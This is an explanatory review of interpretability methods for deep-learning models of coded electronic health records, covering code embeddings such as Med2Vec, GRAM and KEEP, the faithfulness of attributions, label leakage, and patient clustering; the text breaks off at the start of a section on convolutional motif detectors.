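# Interpretability of Deep-Learning Models of Electronic Health Records: What Embeddings, Motifs and Attention Show, and Where They Mislead

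## Coded medical records and what it means to explain a model that reads them

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's care. It holds free text, scans, laboratory values and a dated list of codes, which are standard labels for the patient's diagnoses, procedures and medications. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained deep neural networks on very large collections of these lists to predict events such as a readmission, a death in hospital or a first episode of heart failure. Such a network can contain many millions of learned numbers, none of them labeled with a medical meaning. Interpretability researchers try to determine which diseases the network has learned to recognize and which parts of a patient's history raised or lowered the estimated risk.

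Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues argue in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) that a doctor who can see why a model gave its advice can reject bad advice before acting on it, and that an engineer can use explanations to find and repair faults. But an explanation is also the output of a calculation, and it can be wrong even when it looks sensible.

### A record in codes

Here is an invented patient, a woman of 67, with three visits.

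| Visit | Diagnoses | Procedures | Medications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2021, clinic | E11.9 type 2 diabetes; I10 high blood pressure | none | A10BA02 metformin; C09AA03 lisinopril |
| 14 June 2022, clinic | E11.9; I10; R06.02 shortness of breath | 93306 heart ultrasound (echocardiogram) | C03CA01 furosemide, a diuretic |
| 2 November 2022, six-day admission | I11.0 hypertensive heart disease with heart failure; I50.9 heart failure; E11.9 | 5A09357 breathing support through a pressurised mask | C03CA01 |

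The diagnosis codes come from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases. The procedure column mixes CPT codes such as 93306, which American doctors use for billing, with ICD-10-PCS codes, which hospitals use to record inpatient procedures. The drug codes here follow the World Health Organization's ATC system, which sorts drugs by ingredient; American databases often use National Drug Codes instead, which identify particular products. The lists also change. The American diagnosis list in force since October 2026 adds 190 codes and drops 30, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (2026).

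A diagnosis code is an imperfect record of the disease it names. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* points out that coders usually assign codes for reimbursement after the patient has gone home, and that a code may stand for a condition the doctor was only considering. In the invented record, code I10 disappears in November even though the patient still has high blood pressure, because American coding rules combine high blood pressure and heart failure into I11.0.

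Code groupers, which are published schemes that merge thousands of codes into a few hundred clinical categories, reduce such quirks. The best-known American one comes from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Its *Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR) for ICD-10-CM Diagnoses* sorts more than 70,000 diagnosis codes into over 530 categories, and one code may belong to several. The software notes *ccsr dx* list I11.0, for instance, under both heart failure and hypertension with complications. The companion *Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR) for ICD-10-PCS Procedures* puts each of more than 80,000 procedure codes into exactly one of over 320 categories. Grouping gives a model more examples per label and a reader fewer labels to study, but loses detail.

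Codes within a visit have no order, so the June row doesn't show whether the furosemide prescription came before or after the ultrasound. The order of visits does matter, since breathlessness before a heart-failure admission means something different from breathlessness after it. In *Multi-layer Representation Learning for Medical Concepts*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) formally define a history as a sequence of visits V₁, V₂, …, V_T, where each visit V_t is a subset of the set C of all codes.

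### From codes to a risk

Suppose a model reads the first two visits and estimates the chance of a heart-failure code within the next year. It first has to turn the codes into numbers. The crudest way is to represent each code as a very long list of 0s with a single 1 in that code's position, which leaves all codes equally far apart. Pneumonia is then no closer to bronchitis than to obesity, as Choi and colleagues observe. An embedding table instead gives each code a short list of learned numbers, e_c. A visit becomes the sum of the embeddings of its codes, v_t = Σ e_c over the codes c in V_t, which does not depend on their order. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce the prediction error, so codes that appear alongside similar codes or precede similar outcomes tend to end up near each other. The simplest complete model adds up the visits, takes a weighted sum,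 z, of the result and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) notes that transformers have generally treated diagnosis codes as atomic identifiers, so two codes for type 2 diabetes start out as unrelated as any other pair.

A recurrent network processes the visits one at a time and keeps a running summary of them, the hidden state h. At each visit it computes a new state from the old state and the new visit, h_t = g(h_{t−1}, v_t), and it computes the risk from the last state. Common versions have gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old state is kept at each step. For the invented patient, the high blood pressure of March 2021 affects the prediction only after the network has combined it with the June visit in the same hidden state. Combining visits this way makes recurrent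 networks good at carrying history forward but hard to interpret.

A convolutional network lays the codes out in a line, which imposes an order on codes within a visit that had none. It then slides small filters along the line. Each filter is a block of weights that spans a few neighbouring codes, perhaps three. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the embeddings of the codes it covers and adds up the products; a large total means a good match. The network usually keeps only the largest total for each filter, wherever in the history it occurred, and computes the risk from these totals. The standard example is Deepr, which *MiGHT-EHR* (2026) describes as a convolutional reader over a linearised sequence of codes.

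Attention lets the model weigh the visits explicitly. A small subnetwork gives each visit a score a_t, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one: α_t = exp(a_t) / Σ exp(a_s). The prediction then uses the weighted sum Σ α_t h_t. Scores of 0 for March and 1.4 for June would give weights of about 0.2 and 0.8. The RETAIN model of 2016 was designed so that people could read its attention. However, Jin and colleagues caution that attention often operates on representations that have already pooled several inputs. If h for June contains information from March, a weight of 0.8 on June is partly a weight on March, so the weights don't show that June mattered four times as much.

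A transformer applies attention between all the items in a record. The input is one long sequence of tokens. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), the sequence starts with age and sex, followed by each visit's codes, with extra tokens for the time between visits. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The match between one token's query and another's key sets the attention weight, and the token's new vector is the weighted sum of the values. Every layer repeats this with several sets of weights in parallel, so there is no single number for how much attention a code received. Transformers are often trained without targeting a particular disease. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict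 the whole set of events at a patient's next visit. To estimate heart-failure risk, they then pool its scores for the codes that define heart failure.

### How to score a prediction, and how the score can deceive

The usual score for such models is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain it as the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Suppose two patients who develop heart failure have predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.3, and three who do not have predicted risks of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Matching each patient in the first group with each in the second gives six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect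 ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on ranking, so dividing every risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though the risks would be absurdly low. Van Calster and colleagues add that no AUC value is a threshold for usefulness, since the measure ignores the consequences of each kind of mistake.

A model can also reach a high AUC by repeating diagnoses already in the record. Chronic diagnoses recur, as diabetes does at all three of the invented patient's visits. Gao and colleagues warn that a model that only repeats old diagnoses may score well on aggregate measures but predict new disease poorly.

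Leakage is a worse problem. It occurs when the input gives away the outcome, typically through information that nobody would have when the prediction is made. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, is found to have appendicitis, develops septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, only the abdominal pain is on file. A model that receives all the codes from that admission uses the code for cardiac arrest to "predict" the death. Codes for palliative care or a do-not-resuscitate order have the same effect. Inputs other than codes can also leak. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its model received the total length of the intensive-care stay, which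 is known only at discharge.

The June visit is a harder case. The doctor has heard about breathlessness, ordered an ultrasound of the heart and started a diuretic, so she or he already suspects heart failure. All of this is on file before the diagnosis, and a model may legitimately use it if the aim is to rank patients already under investigation. If the aim is to warn doctors before they suspect anything, the same codes invalidate the test. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* counts treatment already begun for the condition among the subtler leaks. The Brazilian heart-failure study *Unveiling the gap in heart failure* avoided the problem by dropping everything in the 12 months before the first heart-failure code. That rule would delete the invented patient's June visit and leave the model with diabetes, high blood pressure and two drugs.

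### Is the explanation faithful?

Most explanations of these models are attributions. For an input x with features x₁, …, x_d and a model f, an attribution method returns one score A_i per feature, meant to measure how important x_i was to the prediction f(x). *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this format to compare methods that compute their scores in very different ways. Other explanations describe the model as a whole, for example by listing the codes that share a large value at one position of the embedding.

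An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a clinician. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the two must be kept separate and that tests of faithfulness must not rely on human judgement, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

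The invented patient shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the model puts her risk after the June visit at 0.62, and an attribution method highlights high blood pressure and diabetes. Any cardiologist would find this plausible, because both are well-known risk factors. But if we delete their codes, I10 and E11.9, from the record and run the model again, the risk is still 0.60. If we delete the ultrasound and the furosemide instead, it falls to 0.20. The explanation is unfaithful because the highlighted codes barely affected the prediction.

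A better method highlights the ultrasound and the furosemide. This explanation is faithful to the model, but it would be a mistake to read it as a statement about heart disease. The model has learned that doctors order an ultrasound when they are worried, so cancelling the test would lower the model's estimate without improving the patient's heart.

Researchers have turned the deletion step into two standard measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the highlighted features are removed, here 0.62 − 0.20 = 0.42. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted features are kept. If the ultrasound and the furosemide alone give a risk of 0.57, sufficiency is 0.62 − 0.57 = 0.05. Fan and colleagues use this convention, in which a low value is good. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) instead subtracts the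 size of the change from one, so a high value is good.

Both measures rest on assumptions. If deleting the ultrasound alone moves the risk only from 0.62 to 0.58, that may be because the furosemide carries the same information. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that highlighting methods assume that different inputs contribute independently. In medical records they plainly do not, because one clinical suspicion produces several codes at once. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly to check an explanation against it, so every test is a proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness graded by degree, for a given model, task or kind of input, since an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

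### Is it stable, and is it useful?

An explanation is stable if it stays much the same under changes that should not matter, such as a small edit to the record that does not change the risk. Retraining the model with a new random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights, should not matter either. Some attribution methods also rely on random sampling, and Jin and colleagues warn that these can explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next.

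Jacovi and Goldberg trace the retraining test to a common assumption in the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. This is a strong assumption, because two networks that both give the invented patient 0.62 may reach that score differently. If one relies on the ultrasound and the other on the furosemide, two different explanations would both be correct. Instability therefore does not by itself show that the method is unfaithful, but it is a good reason not to publish either explanation as a finding about heart failure. Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that always highlighted the patient's age would pass every stability test.

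An explanation is useful if it helps people do something better, such as doctors making decisions or engineers finding faults. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would perform better, although the highlighting doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

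Each kind of evidence in this field therefore bears on some of these questions and leaves others open.

| Evidence | What researchers do | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and expert rating | Ask clinicians whether the highlighted codes make sense | Plausibility |
| Removal tests | Delete highlighted codes and rerun the model | Faithfulness, as far as the deletion is a fair test |
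| Retraining tests | Train again with another random seed and compare explanations | Stability |
| Dissection of internal features | Find medical concepts in the network's internal activity, then alter them | Which concepts the model encodes; if altering them changes the prediction, faithfulness |
| Studies of how records come about | Trace who enters a code, when and why | Whether a faithful explanation concerns the disease or the care |
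| Experiments with clinicians | Compare decisions made with and without the explanation | Usefulness |

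## Reading the embeddings of codes and visits

Researchers interpret the embeddings of medical codes either by checking which codes lie close together or by picking one coordinate, a position in the list of learned numbers, and seeing which codes have large values there. The second method requires a stronger assumption, that a single coordinate represents a group of diseases.

### Embeddings from codes that occur together

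The first embeddings of medical codes borrowed their training methods from language research. Skip-gram trains the embedding of a word to predict the words around it. Choi, Schuetz and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Concept Representation Learning from Electronic Health Records*, applied the idea to medical codes and used the result to predict heart failure. If the context is a single visit, the model estimates the probability of finding code j alongside code i as

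p(c_j | c_i) = exp(w_j · w_i) / Σ_k exp(w_k · w_i),

where w_i is the embedding of code i and the dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results. Training raises this probability for codes that share a visit. Diabetes and metformin therefore end up with a large inner product, but so would a surgical procedure and the painkiller that a hospital routinely gives after it.

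GloVe fits embeddings so that their inner products approximate log X_ij, where X_ij is the number of times codes i and j occur together in the whole dataset. *KEEP* (Elhussein, Meddeb and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantity to minimise as Σ f(X_ij)(w_i · w̃_j − log X_ij)², where w̃_j is a second embedding of code j and the weighting f stops the most common pairs from dominating. Skip-gram and GloVe both give each code a single embedding whatever its context, a limitation that *Representation Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Weng and Szolovits, 2019) describes for words. The code for high blood pressure therefore has the same embedding for a patient at a routine check-up as for a patient on dialysis.

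### How Med2Vec works

Med2Vec, which Choi and colleagues published in 2016, extends skip-gram with a layer for visits and constrains the code embeddings to non-negative values. The data came from Children's Healthcare of Atlanta and covered 550,339 patients, about 3.4 million visits and 28,840 different codes.

The model first turns a visit into a binary vector x_t, which has a 1 for each code present and a 0 for every other code. It then computes an intermediate vector,

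u_t = ReLU(W_c x_t + b_c).

The matrix W_c has one column per code and one row per coordinate, b_c is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The model then appends the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, d_t, to u_t and computes the visit embedding, v_t = ReLU(W_v[u_t, d_t] + b_v).

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is a skip-gram loss within each visit, with the columns of ReLU(W_c) as the code embeddings. The second measures how well the visit embedding v_t predicts the codes in the visits just before and after it. W_c therefore has to reflect both which codes occur together and which codes come before or after others.

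Med2Vec's coordinates are easier to read because their values cannot be negative. With signed numbers, a large positive and a large negative value at the same coordinate could both be meaningful. In Med2Vec, a code has more or less of each coordinate, and many of its values are exactly zero. To name a coordinate of the code embedding, the researcher sorts its row of W_c and looks at the top codes. To name a coordinate of the visit embedding, the researcher sorts its row of W_v, finds the code coordinates with the largest weights, and looks at the top codes for each.

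Here is an invented W_c for four codes and two coordinates.

| | Type 2 diabetes | Metformin | Heart failure | Furosemide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Coordinate 2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Sorting the first row puts diabetes and metformin on top, so coordinate 1 looks like a diabetes group, and coordinate 2 looks like a heart-failure group. After ReLU, the embedding of heart failure is (0.2, 1.8) and that of furosemide is (0, 1.6). Their inner product is 2.88, compared with 0.30 for heart failure and metformin. Under the skip-gram formula, the probability of appearing alongside heart failure is 0.37 for furosemide and 0.03 for metformin.

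If the constants are zero, a visit with diabetes, heart failure and furosemide gives u_t a first coordinate of 2.0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.7 and a second of 0.1 + 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.5. A visit coordinate with weights of 0.3 and 1.2 on these two has a value of 4.7. Most of that value comes from the second coordinate of u_t, so a reader would label the visit coordinate "heart failure".

Listing the top codes for a coordinate also misses every code that lowers it. In the example, the furosemide embedding has a zero at coordinate 1, but its raw weight of −0.5 still lowers the visit's "diabetes" value from 2.2 to 1.7.

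### Expert ratings and code groupers

Choi and colleagues first tested the embeddings by having two medical experts rate pairs of codes. Each of the 100 most frequent diagnoses was paired with its five closest diagnoses, five closest medications and five closest procedures. Closeness here means cosine similarity, the inner product after scaling both embeddings to length one. The experts scored each of the 1,500 pairs as 2 (related), 1 (possibly related) or 0 (unrelated). The average score was 1.34 overall, with 1.59 for diagnoses, 1.47 for procedures and 0.95 for medications.

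The experts worked at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, which supplied the data and employed two of the five authors listed on the preprint. Choi and colleagues do not name the experts, so it is unclear whether any were co-authors. No one rated random pairs or the neighbours chosen by skip-gram or GloVe, so it is hard to say how good 1.34 is. The 100 diagnoses were the most frequent ones, so the ratings come from the part of the vocabulary with the most training data.

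To illustrate the low score for medications, Choi and colleagues note that Med2Vec placed ofloxacin, an antibiotic for middle-ear infections, near a type of hearing loss that arises in the inner ear. They grant that the link looks wrong but suggest that the model may have captured a deeper relationship, an explanation that can justify almost any neighbour.

Their second test used code groupers instead of experts. They sorted the diagnosis embeddings into 283 clusters, the number of categories in the older AHRQ grouper, and measured how well the clusters matched the categories. They did the same for medications and procedures with other groupers. The measure is normalised mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and 0 when one carries no information about the other.

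| Method | Diagnoses | Medications | Procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Med2Vec | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Skip-gram | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

GloVe matched the groupers best by a wide margin. Med2Vec did no better than plain skip-gram, even though its training had used the groupers. To simplify the second objective, Choi and colleagues had trained it to predict the grouped codes of neighbouring visits instead of the exact ones. Yet Med2Vec was the best at predicting the codes of a patient's next visit, and its top 30 predictions included about 76% of the code groups that occurred there.

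Agreement with a grouper is a poor guide to how much an embedding has learned about patients. Choi and colleagues point out that the AHRQ grouper files a benign tumour of the cornea under benign tumours and a corneal ulcer under eye disorders, although an eye doctor would see an obvious connection. *xMICD* (2026), a method for comparing patients' diagnosis lists, also separates similarity based on two codes' positions in the classification from similarity based on learned embeddings, which may reflect co-occurrence patterns that the classification lacks.

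Normalised mutual information also needs careful reading, because random clusters score above zero when there are hundreds of them. Two random splits of the hospital's 10,414 diagnosis codes into 283 equal groups would score about 0.38, and very uneven random clusters would score less. Part of GloVe's lead may therefore be due to its clusters being more even in size.

### Six coordinates out of 200

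Neither test examined the labels on the coordinates. For those, Choi and colleagues printed the top ten codes for six of an embedding's 200 coordinates. They chose these six because they correlated strongly with how severely ill the patients were, according to a description of the Med2Vec code on GitHub. The printed codes don't show whether the other 194 coordinates are equally coherent.

Some of the six coordinates are convincing. Coordinate 199 groups cerebral palsy, several forms of paralysis, the muscle relaxant baclofen and wheelchair management, and coordinate 152 groups sports injuries, ankle fractures and knee X-rays. Coordinate 184 is less convincing. Choi and colleagues write that it clearly represents epilepsy, but only one of its ten codes is an epilepsy diagnosis. Six are joint problems, and the other three are a blocked brain artery, a brain scan and a test for blood in the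 stool. The researchers explain that convulsions can cause joint pain, and that Henoch–Schönlein purpura, a childhood disease of the blood vessels, can cause both joint pain and blood in the stool. These links are medically possible, but a reader who saw the codes without the label would more likely call 184 a joint-pain coordinate.

The authors assign coordinate 141 to brain injury and hearing loss, but the first code listed is cystic fibrosis. They connect it to the rest through neurofibromatosis because both diseases are inherited. In coordinate 190, which covers chromosome disorders such as Down's syndrome, they call acquired hypothyroidism an outlier, although an underactive thyroid is common in people with Down's syndrome. Whether a code seems to fit depends on how much medicine the reader knows and how hard they look for a connection. A fair test would be to give clinicians the lists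 without labels, mixed with lists of random codes, and check whether they could tell the two kinds apart.

Visit coordinates are harder to label convincingly than code coordinates. Visit coordinate 50 draws most strongly on code coordinates 112 and 152, so its label combines sickle-cell disease, organ transplants and sports injuries, which no doctor would recognise as a type of patient. A single visit coordinate may respond to several unrelated things, which would also explain why another method failed. Choi and colleagues adjusted an input step by step to find the one that activated a visit coordinate most. The result depended heavily on the starting input, and averaging over several runs did not make it reliable. Sorting the weights hides this problem because it always gives a single answer, even when a coordinate responds strongly to several very different inputs.

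Finally, Choi and colleagues linked coordinates to severity. They trained a logistic regression on the visit embeddings to separate severe from non-severe patients, then worked backwards to the most influential code coordinates, leaving out a ReLU step so that they could solve the equation directly. Chromosome disorders and congenital paralysis ranked highest, a result they call "obviously true in any clinical setting". This checks plausibility. To test faithfulness, they would have needed to set these coordinates to zero and see whether the predicted severity fell.

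### GRAM and rare codes

A code that occurs in only a few visits leaves skip-gram or GloVe little to learn from. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *GRAM*, filled the gap with a medical hierarchy, in which each specific diagnosis belongs to a broader category, which belongs to a still broader one. GRAM gives every code and every category a basic embedding e_j. The final embedding of code i is a weighted average over the code itself and its ancestors, the set A(i):

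g_i = Σ α_ij e_j, summed over j in A(i).

The model computes the attention weights α_ij by scoring each pair of basic embeddings with a small network and applying softmax. If the weights for a rare lung diagnosis are 0.1 on itself, 0.2 on its parent and 0.7 on a broad category of lung disease, its embedding is mostly that of the broad category. The category's embedding is used in every visit that contains any of its descendants, so it is learned from far more data. The model learns the weights together with a recurrent network that predicts the diagnoses of the next visit.

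The fairest comparison uses 7,499 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. Choi and colleagues ranked the diagnosis categories by frequency and counted how often the correct category was among the model's top 20 predictions.

| Model | Rarest fifth | Next fifth | Most common fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, starting from GloVe embeddings | 0.067 | 0.179 | 0.627 |
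| GRAM, random start | 0.056 | 0.102 | 0.636 |
| Recurrent network, each code replaced by its parent | 0.058 | 0.133 | 0.639 |
| Recurrent network, codes only | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.624 |
| GRAM with random ancestors | 0.033 | 0.071 | 0.449 |

The hierarchy helps with uncommon diagnoses, and the last row shows that it has to be the right hierarchy. But replacing each code with its parent, which needs no attention mechanism, produces more than half of the same gain in the second-rarest fifth. The hierarchy makes almost no difference for the most common categories, and every model is close to useless for the rarest. Even in a much larger set of 258,555 adult patients, the best version of GRAM had the right answer among its top five predictions for the rarest diagnoses in only 1.5% of cases.

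GRAM's attention weights can be read as showing how much of each code's embedding comes from its ancestors. Choi and colleagues give four examples from a model that predicts heart failure. A rare form of collapsed lung with only five sibling codes takes most of its embedding from the highest ancestor shown. A rare jaw-joint disorder with 139 siblings relies on its parent, which has pooled data from all of them. Ordinary high blood pressure, a very frequent code with two siblings, relies mostly on its own embedding. Flu vaccination, a frequent code with 103 siblings, has weights similar to the jaw disorder's, but with slightly more on its own embedding. The pattern makes statistical sense, though four chosen examples can't establish that it holds across thousands of codes.

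These weights depend only on the code and its ancestors, so after training they are identical for every patient with that code. Readers can easily mistake them for an explanation of a patient's risk. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues later used the same mechanism for sparse codes in a model of acute kidney injury, in *Contrastive Learning of Temporal Distinctiveness for Survival Analysis in Electronic Health Records* (2023).

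Luo, Xu and Carin (2019), in *Interpretable ICD Code Embeddings with Self- and Mutual-Attention Mechanisms*, used attention to address a different gap in the record. An admission may list ten diagnoses and five procedures without noting which procedure treated which disease. Their model learns embeddings that predict the procedures from the diagnoses, and during training it computes a map that matches diagnoses to procedures within each admission. A reader can inspect the map but cannot check it against the record, which does not contain the matches.

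### Maps of diseases

Researchers often present embeddings as a map. An embedding with hundreds of coordinates can't be drawn directly, so a program such as t-SNE places the codes in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours close where possible. It can't preserve all the distances, so the size of a cluster or the gap between two clusters may mean nothing, and different settings can produce a different map.

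Choi and colleagues' GRAM study maps the embeddings of 2,000 randomly chosen diseases and colours them by the top categories of the hierarchy that GRAM received as input. The colours form separate clusters in GRAM's map but look mixed in GloVe's, and Choi and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence alone can't produce interpretable embeddings. However, GRAM's clusters confirm that the hierarchy survived training, and GloVe, which was trained without the hierarchy, was bound to do worse by that standard.

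The GRAM and Med2Vec studies disagree about the methods that don't use a hierarchy. Skip-gram produced the most orderly map of the methods compared with GRAM, but GloVe scored far higher than skip-gram in the Med2Vec grouper test. The GRAM maps came from adults aged 50 to 90 and were compared visually, while the Med2Vec scores came from a children's hospital and were compared numerically. Because the ranking reverses between two studies with overlapping authors, it is weak support for any general claim about which method is more interpretable.

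Embedding maps have nevertheless remained popular since the paper on the convolutional model Deepr included one in 2016. *METHOD* (2025) presents a transformer for health records and compares the t-SNE map of its diagnosis codes with that of an earlier transformer, ETHOS. It finds signs that the new model's embeddings preserve the clinical hierarchy better.

### Do newer embeddings recover medical knowledge?

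Elhussein and colleagues counted how many known relationships between conditions the embeddings recovered, rather than judging them by eye. They chose eight conditions, including asthma, obesity and type 1 diabetes, and listed other conditions known to occur with each. An embedding recovers a known pair if the two conditions are closer than 95% of pairs made with random conditions, so random embeddings would recover about 5%. The embeddings trained on patient data used UK Biobank records from about 500,000 people. In a separate test, the researchers used each set of embeddings to predict complications and readmissions, and ordered the 11 methods by average rank.

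| Embedding | Built from | Recovered, type 1 diabetes | Recovered, obesity | Average place in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | Hierarchy and co-occurrence | 93% | 93% | 1.62 |
| node2vec | Hierarchy | 27% | 9% | 4.00 |
| BioGPT | Text descriptions of the codes | 27% | 16% | 4.12 |
| GloVe | Co-occurrence | 82% | 64% | 5.19 |

KEEP starts from the node2vec embeddings and adjusts them to fit the co-occurrence counts, with a penalty for moving too far from the originals. It does well on both tests, although GloVe recovered more of the conditions that go with premature birth. The other three rows show the same pattern as the Med2Vec result from nine years earlier: GloVe recovered far more known pairs than node2vec or BioGPT, but predicted worse than either. The recovery test favours GloVe because GloVe is built from counts of which conditions occur together. Obesity and sleep apnoea,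 for example, are in different branches of the disease hierarchy, so node2vec is unlikely to place them close together. A prediction model can still use the hierarchy because it adds its own layers on top of the embeddings and is not limited to comparing distances.

The relationships an embedding recovers therefore depend largely on the information used to build it. *SMI* (2026) tests whether code embeddings identify which codes are ancestors of others. Its best version reached an F-score, a combined measure of missed and false links, of 71.5% for diagnoses and 77.5% for drugs, against 67.1% and 74.5% for SapBERT, a language model trained on medical terms. But SMI builds each embedding using identifiers from a medical hierarchy, so the test partly measures whether the embeddings preserve their input, much as with GRAM's map. Links from diagnoses to drugs are a harder test because they cross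 from one classification to another.

### The same code at another hospital

The invented table for Med2Vec shows why a coordinate can mean different things in different training runs. If we swap the table's two rows, every inner product between codes stays the same, and the visit layer can swap its weights to match. Training favours neither order, so another run could make coordinate 1 the heart-failure group. If embeddings allow negative numbers, rotating all of them together also preserves every inner product. Two hospitals could therefore learn identical relations between codes but get numbers that can't be compared. *Automated Hierarchical Graph Construction for Multi-source Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes such embeddings as lying in non-aligned spaces.

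In *Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data*, Zhou, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in seven hospital systems, six American and one French. Embeddings trained on co-occurrence at a single institution largely preserved the relations between its own codes, but failed to detect relations with codes from other institutions. Rotation is only part of the reason. Another is that 69% of the 50,738 distinct codes were local codes outside the standard vocabularies, such as a laboratory's own label for a blood test. Hospitals also differ in how they treat and code the same illness.

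Researchers now align the embeddings explicitly. *Spherical Mixture Integration for Latent Embedding Alignment across Multi-Source Feature Spaces* (2026) combines records from Mass General Brigham in Boston and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It rotates embeddings of the codes' descriptions to align them with embeddings from patient data, estimating the rotation from codes that have both kinds of embedding. Zhou and colleagues' system, GAME, trains one shared space from co-occurrence counts, medical databases and relations that the language model GPT-4 classified as sound. It distinguished related pairs of codes from random pairs with an AUC of 0.91. It also matched 74% of the Veterans Affairs system's local laboratory codes to the right standard code at the first attempt, while no other method exceeded 62%.

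These scores are evidence that GAME translates well between hospitals, but much weaker evidence that it makes medical discoveries from patient records. Off-the-shelf text embeddings, which used only the descriptions of the codes, slightly outperformed GAME at recognising similar codes. One test also used GPT-4's relevance scores as a proxy for the truth, although GPT-4 had helped choose the relations for training. Zhou and colleagues avoided this flaw in another comparison, which used experts' relevance ratings for six diseases, and GAME again came first.

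### Clusters of patients

Adding up or compressing all the codes in a patient's history gives an embedding of the patient, and clusters of these embeddings might reveal subtypes of a disease. Landi, Glicksberg and colleagues (2020), in *Deep representation learning of electronic health records to unlock patient stratification*, tried this with 1,608,741 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They first checked whether clusters could separate patients with eight known conditions. The average purity, the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common disease, was 31%, compared with 18% for simple code counts. Purity was 80% for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but this is the only one of the eight conditions that typically begins in childhood, so age may explain much of the high purity. Patients with Alzheimer's disease were scattered across a two-dimensional map of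 the embeddings.

Within type 2 diabetes, the method found a mild group, a group with damage to small blood vessels and a group with heart disease. The last two matched groups from an earlier study, but that study's third group, marked by cancer, did not appear. One clinical expert reviewed the subtypes. The Parkinson's subtypes could not be checked against earlier ones in the same way, because the earlier ones were defined by the severity of symptoms, which health records do not measure.

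Later studies have tested clusters in other hospitals. In *Transformer patient embedding using electronic health records enables patient stratification*, Xian, Grabowska and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 34,851 codes from 102,740 patients in a network of American hospitals. They found four clusters among 2,837 patients with colorectal cancer. One had the oldest patients, with a median age at onset of 72, and heart disease was common. Another had the youngest, with a median of 51, and was associated with HIV and complications of pregnancy. A third was associated with cancer that had spread. Records from the University of Washington showed similar patterns and differences in survival between clusters, so the clusters are not just an accident of one dataset. But doctors can already group patients by age, sex and cancer stage using the chart, without an embedding.

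Zhou and colleagues provide a stronger test because they compared clusters with a later outcome. Using only records up to diagnosis, they divided Alzheimer's patients at three hospital systems into two groups, then followed them until they entered a nursing home. The median time to admission was 37 months for the fast-declining group and 86 for the other in Pittsburgh, and 44 and 106 months at Mass General Brigham. The difference remained after adjustment for age, sex, race and ethnicity, so the embeddings contained information about the patients' future. It is less clear what kind of information this was. In Pittsburgh and at Duke, the fast-declining patients had more often received Alzheimer's drugs before their recorded diagnosis, which suggests that some already had more advanced disease when the diagnosis was recorded. Mass General Brigham showed no such pattern, possibly because its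 doctors prescribe or code differently.

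## Convolution filters as detectors of clinical motifs

Doctors often look for combinations, such as kidney failure in a patient who already has diabetes and heart failure. Convolution filters respond to short patterns of this kind, known as clinical motifs, whereas an embedding describes a single code or compresses a whole patient. *Deepr* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2016) built a network around such filters and proposed reading them as a list of the patterns that predict readmission to hospital. Deepr later became a baseline for newer models, including the transformer in *BEHRT* (2019).

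### A medical record as a sentence

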